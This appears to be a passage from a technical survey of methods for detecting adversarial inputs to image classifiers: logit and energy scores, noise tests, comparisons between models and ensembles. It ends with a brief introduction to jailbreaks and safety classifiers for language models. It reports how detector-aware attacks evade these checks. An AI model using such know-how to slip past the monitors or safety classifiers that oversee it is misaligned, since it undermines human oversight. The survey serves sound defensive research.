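| Attacked truck A | 5 | 2 | −4 | 95.2% | −5.05 |
| Attacked truck B | 10 | 6.31 | 6.31 | 95.2% | −10.05 |

A confidence threshold can't distinguish between the clean cat, truck A and truck B. Energy distinguishes truck A from the clean cat, because truck A's logits are all 5 lower, but it doesn't distinguish truck B. The full vector of scores does, because truck B's "truck" score is far higher than a cat image would normally get.

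Liu and colleagues show how the two scores are related:

$$\ln \max_k p_k = E(x) + \max_k Z_k.$$

For the clean cat, this is −10.05 + 10 = −0.05, the logarithm of 0.952. Adding the top logit cancels the overall level of the scores. In a real example, a CIFAR-10 network gave top probabilities of 1.00 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The photograph was unlike the training data, but nobody had attacked it.

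Attacks don't always raise the energy. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) found that the top logit averaged 16.5 for correctly classified handwritten digits, compared with 10.8 for digits attacked with BIM, 8.8 with FGSM and 3.4 with DeepFool. They suggest that an attack can lower the other classes' logits more easily than raise the target's. But on ImageNet, *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) found that PGD usually raised the average logit, which would tend to make an attacked image score as more normal on an energy detector.

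Very high logits can be a sign of an adversarial input. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, studied attacks that continue after the network is 100% confident in the wrong class. Leads of 20 and 40 over the next logit both give a softmax probability that rounds to 1, so the difference is visible only in the logits. They flag the resulting images with a threshold on the logits based on the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of a set of values.

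Neither confidence nor energy offers much protection against an informed attacker. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed attacks at each score on three datasets, neither score caught more than 2.4% of the attacked images at a 5% false-positive rate. Raising the wrong class's logit far above the others strengthens the misclassification and also makes both scores look more normal, so the attacker doesn't have to compromise between fooling the network and avoiding detection.

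### Training a classifier on all the logits

Aigrain and Detyniecki trained a small network, with three layers of 128 units, to predict from a frozen classifier's logits whether the classifier's prediction is correct (1) or wrong (0). They call this "introspection". The training data was 5,000 normal images and 700 from each of eight other groups: three attacks, ordinary mistakes, two kinds of random noise and two other datasets.

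The classifiers made few mistakes on digits, so the researchers provoked some by covering a 7-by-7 patch of the image in black and keeping the images that the classifier then got wrong. These are the AUCs for confidence alone and for introspection:

| Cause of the wrong prediction | Digits, confidence | Digits, introspection | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-10, introspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
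| BIM | 0.760 | 0.958 | 0.144 | 0.979 |
| FGSM | 0.856 | 0.979 | 0.895 | 0.944 |
| DeepFool | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.890 |
| Ordinary mistake | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.676 | 0.698 |

The 0.144 means the CIFAR-10 classifier was usually more confident about BIM images than about images it classified correctly. Introspection fixed this almost completely. On DeepFool images, it did worse than confidence. Their average top probability was only 54%, so a simple confidence threshold works well.

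Introspection would be less useful in practice than its AUCs suggest. When its threshold is set to accept 95% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, it also accepts 7% of BIM images, 56% of FGSM images and 72% of DeepFool images.

Introspection can't separate attacks from ordinary mistakes, because Aigrain and Detyniecki trained it with the same label for both. That is fine for an operator who only wants to withhold doubtful predictions, but they can't tell from an alarm whether anyone has tampered with the image. Ordinary mistakes were also the hardest group to detect on both datasets.

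Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2021), in *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores*, did train their detector to recognise attacks specifically. They attacked every training image, ran the originals and the altered copies through a CIFAR-10 classifier, and trained a support vector machine to tell the two sets of class scores apart. They compared it with an earlier method by Kwon and colleagues, which puts a single threshold on the gap between the top two scores. The table gives the range of detection accuracy across three classifiers, where guessing would give 50%:

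| Attack | Gap between top two | All scores |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 70.4–72.6% | 72.6–82.1% |
| BIM | 81.5–85.5% | 83.6–98.7% |
| CW | 89.9–93.7% | 90.1–93.8% |
| Boundary attack | 96.5–97.5% | 95.5–96.3% |
| CW and BIM mixed | 67.4–70.9% | 84.1–89.9% |

The boundary attack uses only the predicted label and searches for a small change to the image that keeps that label wrong. Against this attack and CW, the extra scores did not improve detection. They helped most when the test mixed CW with BIM. Presumably this is because CW leaves an unusually small gap between the top two scores and BIM an unusually large one, so a single threshold on the gap can't separate clean images from both attacks.

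The low figures for FGSM are partly due to how Uelwer and colleagues counted errors. The classifiers still labeled about 40% of the FGSM images correctly, but accepting those images counted as an error for the detector. They always trained the detector on the attacks they tested it on. They also didn't report how it treated the 6% to 7% of clean test images that the classifiers got wrong, so their results don't show whether it can tell an attack from an ordinary mistake.

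### A limit on the gap between the top two scores

The gap between the top two logits, called the margin, has one advantage over the other scores: an attacker's budget limits how large it can be. Suppose that changing an image by an L2 distance of $d$ can move the vector of logits by at most $L \cdot d$. The difference between any two logits can then change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,d$. The attacker must first use up the correct class's lead, $q(x)$, and only what remains can give the wrong class a lead of its own. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove that

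$$q(x') \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon - q(x).$$

With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a clean image with a lead of 0.30 can become an adversarial image with a lead of at most 0.41. The operator doesn't know the original lead, but it can't be negative. A detector that flags every lead up to 0.71 will therefore catch all successful attacks within the budget, even if the attacker knows the rule, but it will also flag every clean image with a lead that small.

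For an ordinary network, the provable values of $L$ are so large that the detector would flag almost every input. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate $L$ near each input by altering the image until its label changes and measuring how quickly the margin shrinks. On a CIFAR-10 network, their detectors flagged every attack they tried within the budget, but the mathematical guarantee covered only 62% to 82% of those attacks.

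At a budget of 0.5, one version of the detector refused 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, but that isn't an option for an operator who can't change the network. At a budget of only 0.1, on a different network, the detectors flagged every attack and refused 3.6% of clean images.

### How scores move under noise

A small margin may also be a poor sign of an attack. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured how far CIFAR-10 images lay from the nearest class boundary. Images attacked with PGD were slightly further away than clean ones, with an average L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27.

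The attacked images differed from clean ones in how their scores changed when the researchers added random noise. An attacked image lies in a narrow cone where the attack works, and most directions from it lead back towards the original class. Noise therefore tends to push the image out of the cone and raise the original class's score relative to the others, though usually not enough to make that class the top prediction again.

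The test has four steps:

1. For the predicted class $y$ and each other class $z$, compute the log-odds, $f_{y,z}(x) = Z_z(x) - Z_y(x)$. This equals $\ln(p_z/p_y)$, so probabilities are enough.
2. Add random noise to the image many times and record how the log-odds change.
3. Subtract the average change for clean images with the same pair of classes, divide by the standard deviation, and average the results over the noise.
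4. Flag the image if the result for any class $z$ exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the test flags about 1% of clean images.

Suppose an image has logits of 12 for "dog" and 8 for "cat", and noise changes them to 9 and 8 on average. The log-odds of "cat" over "dog" rise from −4 to −1. If they normally rise by 0.5 for clean dog images, with a standard deviation of 0.5, this image's rise of 3 is 5 standard deviations above average. The network still predicts "dog", but the test suggests the image was originally a cat.

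The test caught 93.8% to 99.1% of images attacked with PGD at 8/255 on three CIFAR-10 networks, with false-positive rates of 0.2% to 1.4%. On five ImageNet networks, with a budget of 2/255, it caught at least 99.6%. For CW on CIFAR-10, it caught 91.6%, but the false-positive rate rose to 4.8%. Roth and colleagues describe the test as independent of the attack, but they say they calibrated it on L-infinity attacks and could probably do better on CW by recalibrating.

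They also tried an attacker who knows about the noise and averages the attack's objective over 100 noisy copies at each step, to find a change that survives noise. The test still caught 71% to 81% of this attacker's images, while flagging 3% to 5% of clean ones. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that other researchers later exposed flaws in the test by using PGD with an objective designed for it.

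*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) applies a simpler noise test to medical images. The networks choose between two labels, such as "pneumonia" and "healthy", for chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina, and each network has one output between 0 and 1. The test adds noise to an image eight times, takes the median change in this output, and flags the image if that median is more than twice the standard deviation for clean images.

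Across three networks, three datasets and four attacks, the test caught an average of 94.8% of attacked images and flagged 3.0% of clean ones. The conditions favoured the test, because each attack stopped as soon as the label changed, which probably made it easy for noise to change the label back. The researchers also excluded failed attacks and images that the network already got wrong.

For one network, they reported results on all 624 chest X-rays, including those the network misclassified. The test detected 86.1% of the images after attack and flagged 3.0% of the clean versions. If the threshold was the same for both groups, it flagged about 17 of the 557 clean images that the network classified correctly and about 2 of the 67 it got wrong. So the test, unlike introspection, seems to respond to attacks but not to most ordinary mistakes. That fits the idea of a cone, since there is no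 obvious reason why the correct class should surround an ordinary mistake. But this evidence comes from only one network and one dataset.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska acknowledge that the test will be weaker against attacks that add a patch to an image, because mild noise does not disrupt a patch much, but they argue that a doctor would notice a patch on a scan. They leave tasks with more than two classes to future work. They are less cautious about attackers who know about the method. They argue that an attack that withstands noise is hard to create and conclude that nobody could craft one for their method, but they did not try to craft one themselves. The attack by Roth and colleagues, which averages over noisy copies, is an obvious candidate.

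A detector can disturb the image in other ways. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. In a pilot with 100 images per category, filtering changed one deepfake classifier's logit by an average of 31.06 for attacked images and 0.85 for real ones. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) slides a mask across the image and measures how much the network's confidence fluctuates, because it fluctuates more for attacked images.

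### Seventy prompts outside the list of classes

A model such as CLIP can give a detector more scores because it can compare an image with any sentence, not just those that name the classes. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, by the two researchers who built the verifier, uses 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. Here the CLIP-style model is itself the protected network, whereas in A4D it is separate from the protected network.

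The detector summarises the 70 similarities, which make up the "response profile", in 43 numbers:

- Thirty describe the seven categories. They include the average, spread and maximum similarity in each, and how evenly the similarities are divided among the categories.
- Eight describe agreement between related prompts. The detector links prompts whose text embeddings are similar and checks whether the image has similar scores for both.
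- Two measure how far the scores in the image's two strongest categories lie from those of clean images, using the Mahalanobis distance.
- Two measure how much the image's embedding and scores change under weak transformations, such as a small shift or a slight blur.
- The last is the length of the image's embedding. The method scales every embedding to length 1 beforehand, so, as defined, this number carries no information.

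The main measure of agreement is

$$E_G = \sum_{i<j} A_{ij}(s_i - s_j)^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the image's similarity to prompt $i$ and $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between two prompts. If two prompts with a link of 1 have similarities of 0.25 and 0.24, they add 0.0001 to the total. If an attack lowers the second to 0.15, they add 0.01, a hundred times as much.

A small network with three hidden layers then classifies the 43 numbers as clean or adversarial. On CIFAR-10 with PGD, it caught 74% of attacked images at a 5% false-positive rate using the category numbers alone. Adding the two transformation measurements raised this to 88%, a larger gain than any other group gave, and using all 43 numbers raised it to 93%. As in the noise tests, changes in the scores seem especially informative. Measuring them is slow because the model must process four versions of each image, which takes about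 29 milliseconds, compared with 6 for a confidence score.

The researchers tested the detector on three datasets and three CLIP-style models. The attacks included MI-FGSM, a version of BIM with momentum, and Flow, which bends the image slightly instead of changing its brightness. When training and test images came from the same attack, the AUC ranged from 0.910 to almost 1. When they trained the detector on PGD and tested it on the other four attacks, the AUC ranged from 0.901 to 0.998. This drop is much smaller than the one Gong and colleagues saw when they tested their image-based detector on a different attack.

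The detector's advantage over simple confidence was uneven. For CW on CIFAR-10, confidence had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.73, while the response profile reached at least 0.97. But on Tiny-ImageNet, confidence did better in 6 of the 15 combinations of model and attack. For CW against ViT-B/32, for example, confidence scored 0.995 and the detector scored 0.917.

Detector-aware attacks reduced the average AUC to 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10. The best of four detectors based on distances between embeddings scored 0.693 and 0.752 under the same procedure. On the earlier bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUC of 0.793 would catch only about 31% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. The paper doesn't explain how the attack balanced evading the detector against fooling the model, so a better-tuned attack might lower these AUCs further.

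## What does a comparison between models add?

An attack exploits the weights of one network, so it may affect a second network differently. The second network may still recognise the picture or make a different mistake. Either way, the two networks disagree, and a detector can treat the disagreement as evidence of tampering. But if the attack transfers and both networks choose the same wrong label, comparing their labels won't detect it.

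The simplest score, which the verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far also uses, depends on how much probability the auxiliary model gives to the protected network's label $y$. With $f_k$ and $g_k$ as the probabilities that the protected network and the auxiliary model give to class $k$, the score is

$$s(x) = 1 - g_y(x), \qquad y = \arg\max_k f_k(x).$$

Another option is the L1 distance between the two sets of probabilities, $\sum_k |f_k(x) - g_k(x)|$, which ranges from 0 for identical outputs to 2 when the models assign probability 1 to different classes.

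Suppose the image is a photograph of a cat and an attacker wants the protected network to label it "dog". The probabilities below are for cat, dog and truck, in that order:

| Case | Protected network | Auxiliary model | $1 - g_y$ | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.88, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Attack does not transfer | 0.03, 0.96, 0.01 | 0.80, 0.17, 0.03 | 0.83 | 1.58 |
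| Auxiliary model makes a different mistake | 0.03, 0.96, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.62 |
| Attack transfers to the same label | 0.03, 0.96, 0.01 | 0.06, 0.91, 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

When an attack causes both models to predict the same wrong label, both scores are lower than for the clean image, so no threshold could catch the attack without also flagging the clean image. The models also disagree without any attack whenever one of them makes an ordinary mistake. So the method needs an auxiliary model that is accurate on clean inputs but doesn't share the protected network's weaknesses.

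### Training a detector on two sets of outputs

In *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018) trained a detector to recognize suspicious mismatches between two classifiers' outputs. For CIFAR-10, they trained two classifiers with different architectures, VGG16 and ResNet50, and combined the ten probabilities from each into a list of 20 numbers. They then trained a support vector machine on these lists to tell clean images from attacked ones. Each attack targeted one of the two classifiers, chosen at random.

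The detector classified 91% to 93% of images correctly for FGSM, BIM, JSMA and DeepFool. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost as high, at 89% to 93%, when it was trained on one of these attacks and tested on another. Training it on images with ordinary blur or noise instead gave accuracies of 67% to 85% on the four attacks.

Two features of the experiment probably helped the detector. First, the attacks increased the distortion only until the targeted classifier made a mistake. Monteiro and colleagues chose such small changes because they are hard to detect. That is true for a detector that looks for noise in the image, but the changes may be easy to detect by comparing models, since a change that barely fools one classifier is unlikely to fool another. Second, the images came from the classifiers' own training set. Two classifiers usually agree on images whose labels they have both learned,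 but each of these misclassified about 8% of new images. They would not always misclassify the same ones, so they would sometimes disagree on new images that had not been attacked.

In 2022, Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues, in *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier*, paired an ordinary classifier with one that is harder to attack. Both are 18-layer ResNets, but the robust one sees a scrambled image. A secret key determines how to shuffle the pixel values within each small block, and the classifier learns to recognise images shuffled in this way. The detector receives the logits of both classifiers. The table shows how many CIFAR-10 images each classifier labelled correctly, and the detector's AUC when trained and tested on the same attack:

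| Images | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 91.6% | |
| FGSM | 55.7% | 81.2% | 0.805 |
| PGD | 10.0% | 88.2% | 1.000 |
| CW | 10.0% | 91.1% | 0.952 |
| JSMA | 10.4% | 74.3% | 0.952 |

In the same tests, the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues had an AUC of only 0.727 for CW but 0.994 for FGSM. Osakabe and colleagues explain their own detector's weak result on FGSM by saying that the attack was weak, leaving more than half the images correctly classified and so producing little disagreement. This explains part of the result. A detector that flagged every FGSM image that the ordinary classifier got wrong, and nothing else, would have an accuracy of 72% under their way of counting, and theirs reached 74%. But when they trained their detector on CW and tested it on FGSM, its accuracy was 55%, so it must have missed many successful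 attacks.

### Simple models that imitate the network

An auxiliary model doesn't have to be another deep network. Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, trained simple models, such as logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines, to reproduce the protected network's predictions. They call these models surrogates and combine several by voting. They tried three rules for flagging an image:

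- The surrogate predicts a different label from the network.
- The L1 distance between their probabilities is too large.
- The surrogate's confidence in its own prediction is too low, whether or not it agrees with the network.

On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, surrogates could work from the raw pixels. On CIFAR-10, they were too inaccurate to be useful unless they received the protected network's last hidden representation. These are the percentages of successful CIFAR-10 attacks that each rule caught, with ε on a scale from 0 to 1:

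| Images | Different label | L1 distance | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 83.6 | 68.5 | 53.5 |
| DeepFool | 83.0 | 68.4 | 57.3 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 81.6 | 99.8 | 100 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 56.2 | 100 | 100 |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 22.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Clean images wrongly flagged | 4.1 | 5.9 | 7.3 |

Even the smaller of these budgets is about three times the usual 8/255. Under strong PGD attacks, the surrogates mostly predicted the same wrong label as the network, as expected, because they took its corrupted activations as input. The probabilities still revealed the attack. The columns are not strictly comparable because the rules used different combinations of surrogates, but they suggest that an attack can transfer the wrong label to the surrogates and still leave a visible mismatch.

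Combining the label and confidence rules made up for the weaknesses of each. Feldsar and colleagues report that the combination detected 98.3% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and flagged 4.7% of clean ones. However, the summary scores they calculate from these two rates imply a detection rate of about 93%, and the lower figure fits the results for individual attacks better.

They also tested an attacker who knew the protected network completely and knew which kinds of surrogate the defender used, but had to train substitute surrogates on similar data. On CIFAR-10, this attacker reduced the detection rate to 69% for the label rule, 51% for the distance rule and 72% for the confidence rule. On handwritten digits, the distance rule caught only 17%. Its threshold was so loose that the network and a surrogate could choose different labels without triggering the rule.

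### Choosing a very different auxiliary model

*Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2025) returns to the simple score $1 - g_y(x)$, which needs no attacked images for training. It first compares four auxiliary models for a VGG19 network trained on CIFAR-10. On PGD images that VGG19 had wrongly labelled "airplane", an ordinary ResNet34 also gave "airplane" a high probability, because the attack had transferred from one convolutional network to another. An adversarially trained ResNet34, CLIP and a vision transformer all gave the label a low probability. The vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and has a very different architecture from VGG19, worked best.

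With the vision transformer as the auxiliary model, comparing models gave an average AUC over ten attack settings of 0.993 on CIFAR-10 and 0.983 on ImageNet, where the protected network was a ResNet50. On CIFAR-10, CW and DeepFool were among the easiest attacks to detect this way, with AUCs above 0.99, although they were the hardest for the image-based detector A4D. The lowest AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.970, for VNI-FGSM, an attack designed to transfer between models. These results suggest that a model comparison and an image-based detector could complement each other.

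*Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* describes an older method that compares the protected network with a "dual" classifier whose decision boundary is deliberately altered. In Han and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the method's average AUC was 0.821, or 0.876 when they trained it on attacks against the protected network itself.

The choice of score mattered most when the protected network was adversarially trained. The simple score still had an average AUC of 0.993 on CIFAR-10, but the AUC for the L1 distance between all the probabilities fell from 0.990 to 0.789. An adversarially trained network is less confident, so its probabilities differ from those of a confident auxiliary model even when both predict the right label. The simple score avoids this problem because it takes only the label from the protected network.

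These AUCs probably make the detector look better than it would be in use. Han and colleagues tested only images that the protected network had classified correctly before the attack. VGG19 classified 92.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and the vision transformer 98.4%, so the transformer must be right and VGG19 wrong on at least 6% of clean images. The detector would flag many of these clean images as adversarial. An operator who can run the vision transformer might also reasonably consider using it for the predictions instead of VGG19.

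### What makes an attack transfer?

Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, distinguish whether an attack transfers to the auxiliary model at all from whether it makes both models give the same wrong label. They compared a small digit classifier with a triplet network, which learns to place images of the same digit close together. FGSM images made against the classifier fooled the triplet network 1,060 times, but the detector missed only 70 of the images because it flags any image that the two models label differently. The two models agreed on about 91% of normal images.

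Their explanation of transfer rests on the networks' gradients. For a small change to the image, a network's score changes in proportion to how far the change goes in the direction of that network's gradient. If an attacker moves the image a distance $d$ along the protected network's gradient, and $\theta$ is the angle between this and the auxiliary model's gradient $\nabla g$, the auxiliary model's score changes by about

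$$d\,\lVert \nabla g \rVert \cos\theta.$$

The attack moves the auxiliary model's score as much as any change of that size could when the two models' gradients point the same way, and hardly at all when they are perpendicular. To test this, Adam and colleagues trained eight pairs of digit classifiers to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have perpendicular ones. Attacks transferred in a way that would escape a detector at a median rate of about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones.

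Perpendicular gradients protect well against accidental transfer, but much less well against an attacker who can calculate both gradients. The paper suggests that they would also make it difficult to fool both models on purpose, since progress against one might not help against the other, but that progress needn't hurt either. If the two gradients are perpendicular and equally long, an attacker can take a step of length $d$ along each, for a total change of $\sqrt{2}\,d$, only 41% larger than for one model.

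Han and colleagues' results fit this. When they used PGD with a budget of 8/255 to push both models toward the same wrong label, the AUC fell from 0.985 on both datasets to 0.581 on CIFAR-10 and 0.793 on ImageNet. When the protected network was adversarially trained, the AUC stayed at 0.872 on CIFAR-10 and 0.860 on ImageNet.

An auxiliary model is not automatically safe from attacks on the protected network just because it is a different kind of model. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) cites earlier evidence that attacks transfer strongly within a family of architectures and weakly between families, which seems to favour making the auxiliary model as different as possible. But the paper's main conclusion is that hand-designed image features provide no defence against attacks transferred from neural networks.

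Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, found that similar models can even work better. They compared models with different jobs in a driving system. One draws a box around each object, and the other marks the exact pixels that each object covers. Two detections match if they have the same label and overlap enough. If $C_{\text{det}}$ and $C_{\text{seg}}$ are the shares of each model's detections that have a match in the other, the consistency score is

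$$C = \frac{2\,C_{\text{det}}\,C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}} + C_{\text{seg}}}.$$

If one model finds ten objects, the other finds eight, and six objects match, the matching shares are 0.6 and 0.75, and the score is 0.67. A low score indicates an attack.

Researchers attacked 1,000 street scenes using projected gradient descent (PGD) with a perturbation limit of 16/255, then compared the outputs of 30 pairs of models to detect the attacks. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85. The best pairs, at 0.999, had similar architectures, even though attacks transferred most easily between them. In one such pair, an attack on the model that draws boxes around objects also reduced the other model's accuracy score from 19.8 to 1.5, but the two models detected different numbers of nonexistent objects in different places. Similar models also agreed more closely on clean images, so a mismatch between them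 is stronger evidence of an attack.

This doesn't contradict Han and colleagues' result, because two classifiers that each produce one label can easily make the same mistake, while two models that each list dozens of objects are unlikely to produce the same list of errors by accident. Chen and colleagues' attack was also crude and disrupted the whole scene. If an attacker hid just one pedestrian from the box-drawing model in a scene of 20 objects, and the models agreed on the other 19, their agreement score would be 0.97, higher than the 0.91 that one of Chen and colleagues' pairs averaged on clean images. Chen and colleagues did detect a physical patch that made a model misread traffic signs, but an attack on one object among many should be tested separately.

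An attack designed to fool both models and make their outputs agree raised the consistency score for this pair to 0.52, compared with 0.34 for an attack designed only to fool both. The detector's AUC was still 0.95, though the researchers acknowledge that a better-designed attack might lower it.

The evidence from text is also mixed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports strong disagreement among four text-safety classifiers when an attack targeted only one of them. Whether the models belonged to the same family explained about 1% of the variation, and the two models that disagreed most were from the same family. Four models are too few to show that architecture doesn't matter.

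### A test with 1,024 extra networks

A detector that uses several models may do better simply because it has more parts. In *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances*, Steinberg and Munro (2021) designed an experiment to separate the benefit of extra models from the benefit of extra detectors.

The experiment used one CIFAR-10 classifier as the target of attack and 1,024 more to supply hidden representations. All 1,025 had the same 18-layer architecture and differed only in their random initial weights. The attacked network classified 91.95% of test images correctly, and the others averaged 92.22%. The detectors used only the other networks' representations of each image, and none from the attacked network.

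The main experiment works as follows:

1. Choose $N$ of the extra networks and run the image through each of them.
2. Take the 512 activations just before the final layer of each network.
3. Give each network's activations to its own detector, a small neural network with 100 hidden units, which outputs a probability $P_i$ that the image is adversarial.
4. Average the results: $P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i P_i$.

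The control also uses $N$ detectors, but they all read the same single network and differ only in their initial weights. Any advantage over the control must therefore come from having more networks to read. Steinberg and Munro repeated each test 100 times with different choices of networks and images. The table shows the average accuracy with ten detectors on an even mix of clean and attacked images:

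| Training attack | Test attack | One network | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 0.836 | 0.892 |
| BIM | BIM | 0.805 | 0.864 |
| CW | CW | 0.883 | 0.937 |
| BIM | FGSM | 0.783 | 0.839 |
| BIM | CW | 0.785 | 0.840 |
| FGSM | CW | 0.643 | 0.661 |
| CW | BIM | 0.699 | 0.727 |
| CW | FGSM | 0.602 | 0.601 |

When the training and test attacks were the same, using ten networks cut errors by 30% to 46%. Adding detectors to the same network helped much less. For FGSM, going from one detector to ten raised accuracy from 0.819 to 0.836.

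Averaging helps when the detectors make different mistakes. If three detectors give an adversarial image probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, the average of 0.63 corrects the first detector's mistake. If they give it 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25, the average still misses it. Extra networks brought no gain for detectors trained on CW and tested on FGSM, probably because all of them were trained on the wrong attack and so missed the same images.

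Even the best of these accuracies is too low for most operators. The FGSM result is also hard to interpret, because 21% of the altered images did not fool the attacked network. All the attacks were fixed, and Steinberg and Munro left tests against stronger attackers to future work.

### Why was the attack that transferred best also the easiest to detect?

If detection depended on attacks failing to transfer, CW should have been the hardest attack to detect in this experiment. It was the easiest:

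| Attack | Attacked network's accuracy | Other networks' average accuracy | Detection accuracy, ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.13% | 61.69% | 0.892 |
| BIM | 0.61% | 41.09% | 0.864 |
| CW | 0.07% | 5.86% | 0.937 |

The CW images fooled the other networks about 94% of the time, yet a detector using those networks' hidden representations could still recognise them. Steinberg and Munro don't say whether the networks were fooled into the same wrong label, but this would hardly matter in the main experiment. Each detector uses one network's hidden representations and has no access to any network's labels, so it can't be relying on disagreement between labels. It must be using some difference between the hidden representations of attacked and clean images, and this difference evidently survives when the network is fooled. For example, an attacked image of a cat that a network labels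 "dog" can still produce different activations from an image of a real dog.

A simpler possible explanation is the size of the changes to the image. Steinberg and Munro raised CW's confidence setting from 0 to 100, which requires the wrong class to win by a huge margin and helps the attack transfer. This takes larger changes. FGSM and BIM could change each value by at most 3 brightness steps, or an L2 distance of about 0.65 in total, but CW had no such limit, and the paper doesn't report how large CW's changes were. Larger changes would make an attack both more likely to transfer and easier to detect, even if transfer and detectability had no deeper connection. Chen and colleagues found that detection improved as they raised the perturbation budget from 1/255 to 16/255.

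The poor performance of CW-trained detectors on FGSM images supports this explanation, since Metzen and colleagues also found that detectors trained on strong attacks missed weak ones. But size can't explain all the results. If CW's changes were just larger versions of BIM's, detectors trained on BIM should have been at least as accurate on CW as on BIM. With ten networks, their accuracy was 0.840 on CW and 0.864 on BIM. Detectors trained on FGSM did much worse on CW, at 0.661. CW's changes must therefore also differ in kind. The experiment shows that a transferred attack can leave traces in the networks it fools, but not that a transferred attack of the usual size would be as easy to detect. Repeating it with CW at several confidence settings, and with BIM images altered by the same L2 distance, would help to settle the question.

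### What do the extra models cost?

Each of Steinberg and Munro's networks has about 11.2 million parameters, so the full set of 1,025 has about 11.5 billion. They trained them all on a desktop computer with one graphics card, which was feasible because CIFAR-10 images are tiny. Detection with ten extra networks of this size takes about eleven times as much computation per image as the protected network alone, plus a little for the detectors.

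The amount of computation a detector needs depends heavily on how it uses the networks. Steinberg and Munro also tried taking a single activation from each network and giving all of them to one detector. With 1,024 networks, this reached an accuracy of 0.890 for FGSM, almost the same as using all 512 activations from each of ten networks. With 512 activations in total, accuracy was 0.868 when each came from a different network and 0.820 when they all came from one. Using different networks therefore helps, but running a whole network to obtain one activation is a very inefficient use of computation.

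Comparisons with one auxiliary model need fewer computing resources. Monteiro and colleagues' detector needs two predictions per image, and the second classifier can also help classify clean images. Feldsar and colleagues' surrogates on CIFAR-10 reuse activations that the protected network has already computed. The overhead is lowest where a system already runs several models for other reasons, as in Chen and colleagues' driving example. One of their best pairs takes up 350 MB and processes 20 images per second, but a car that needs both models anyway only has to compare their outputs.

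## Do the same detectors work for language models?

Most of the designs described so far have counterparts for language models. A detector can examine the user's text, the model's hidden layers or the model's answer, and it can use a second model to do so. But detectors for language models have to detect different things, so researchers build and test them differently.

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attacker can replace a token with another one but can't shift it by 8/255, as they could a pixel value. The attacker also usually writes the whole prompt, so there is no original to measure a distance from. A picture inside a prompt still has a budget, as in the visual jailbreak tests of FeatureLens. With images, a small ε also made it safe to assume that the altered picture still showed the same thing. With text, researchers have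 to check whether an altered prompt still asks for the same thing, usually by grading the answer it produces.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a chemical weapon. In *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) distinguish attacks that force a model to produce what the attacker wants from attacks that only make its output wrong. A jailbreak has to be the first kind, because someone who wants to follow the instructions needs them to be correct.

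Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in some field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a novice attempting a complex process needs help with many steps and can't tell good answers from bad ones. If the novice has an independent 60% chance of getting a full answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. A safeguard that sometimes fails may therefore still prevent most of the harm.

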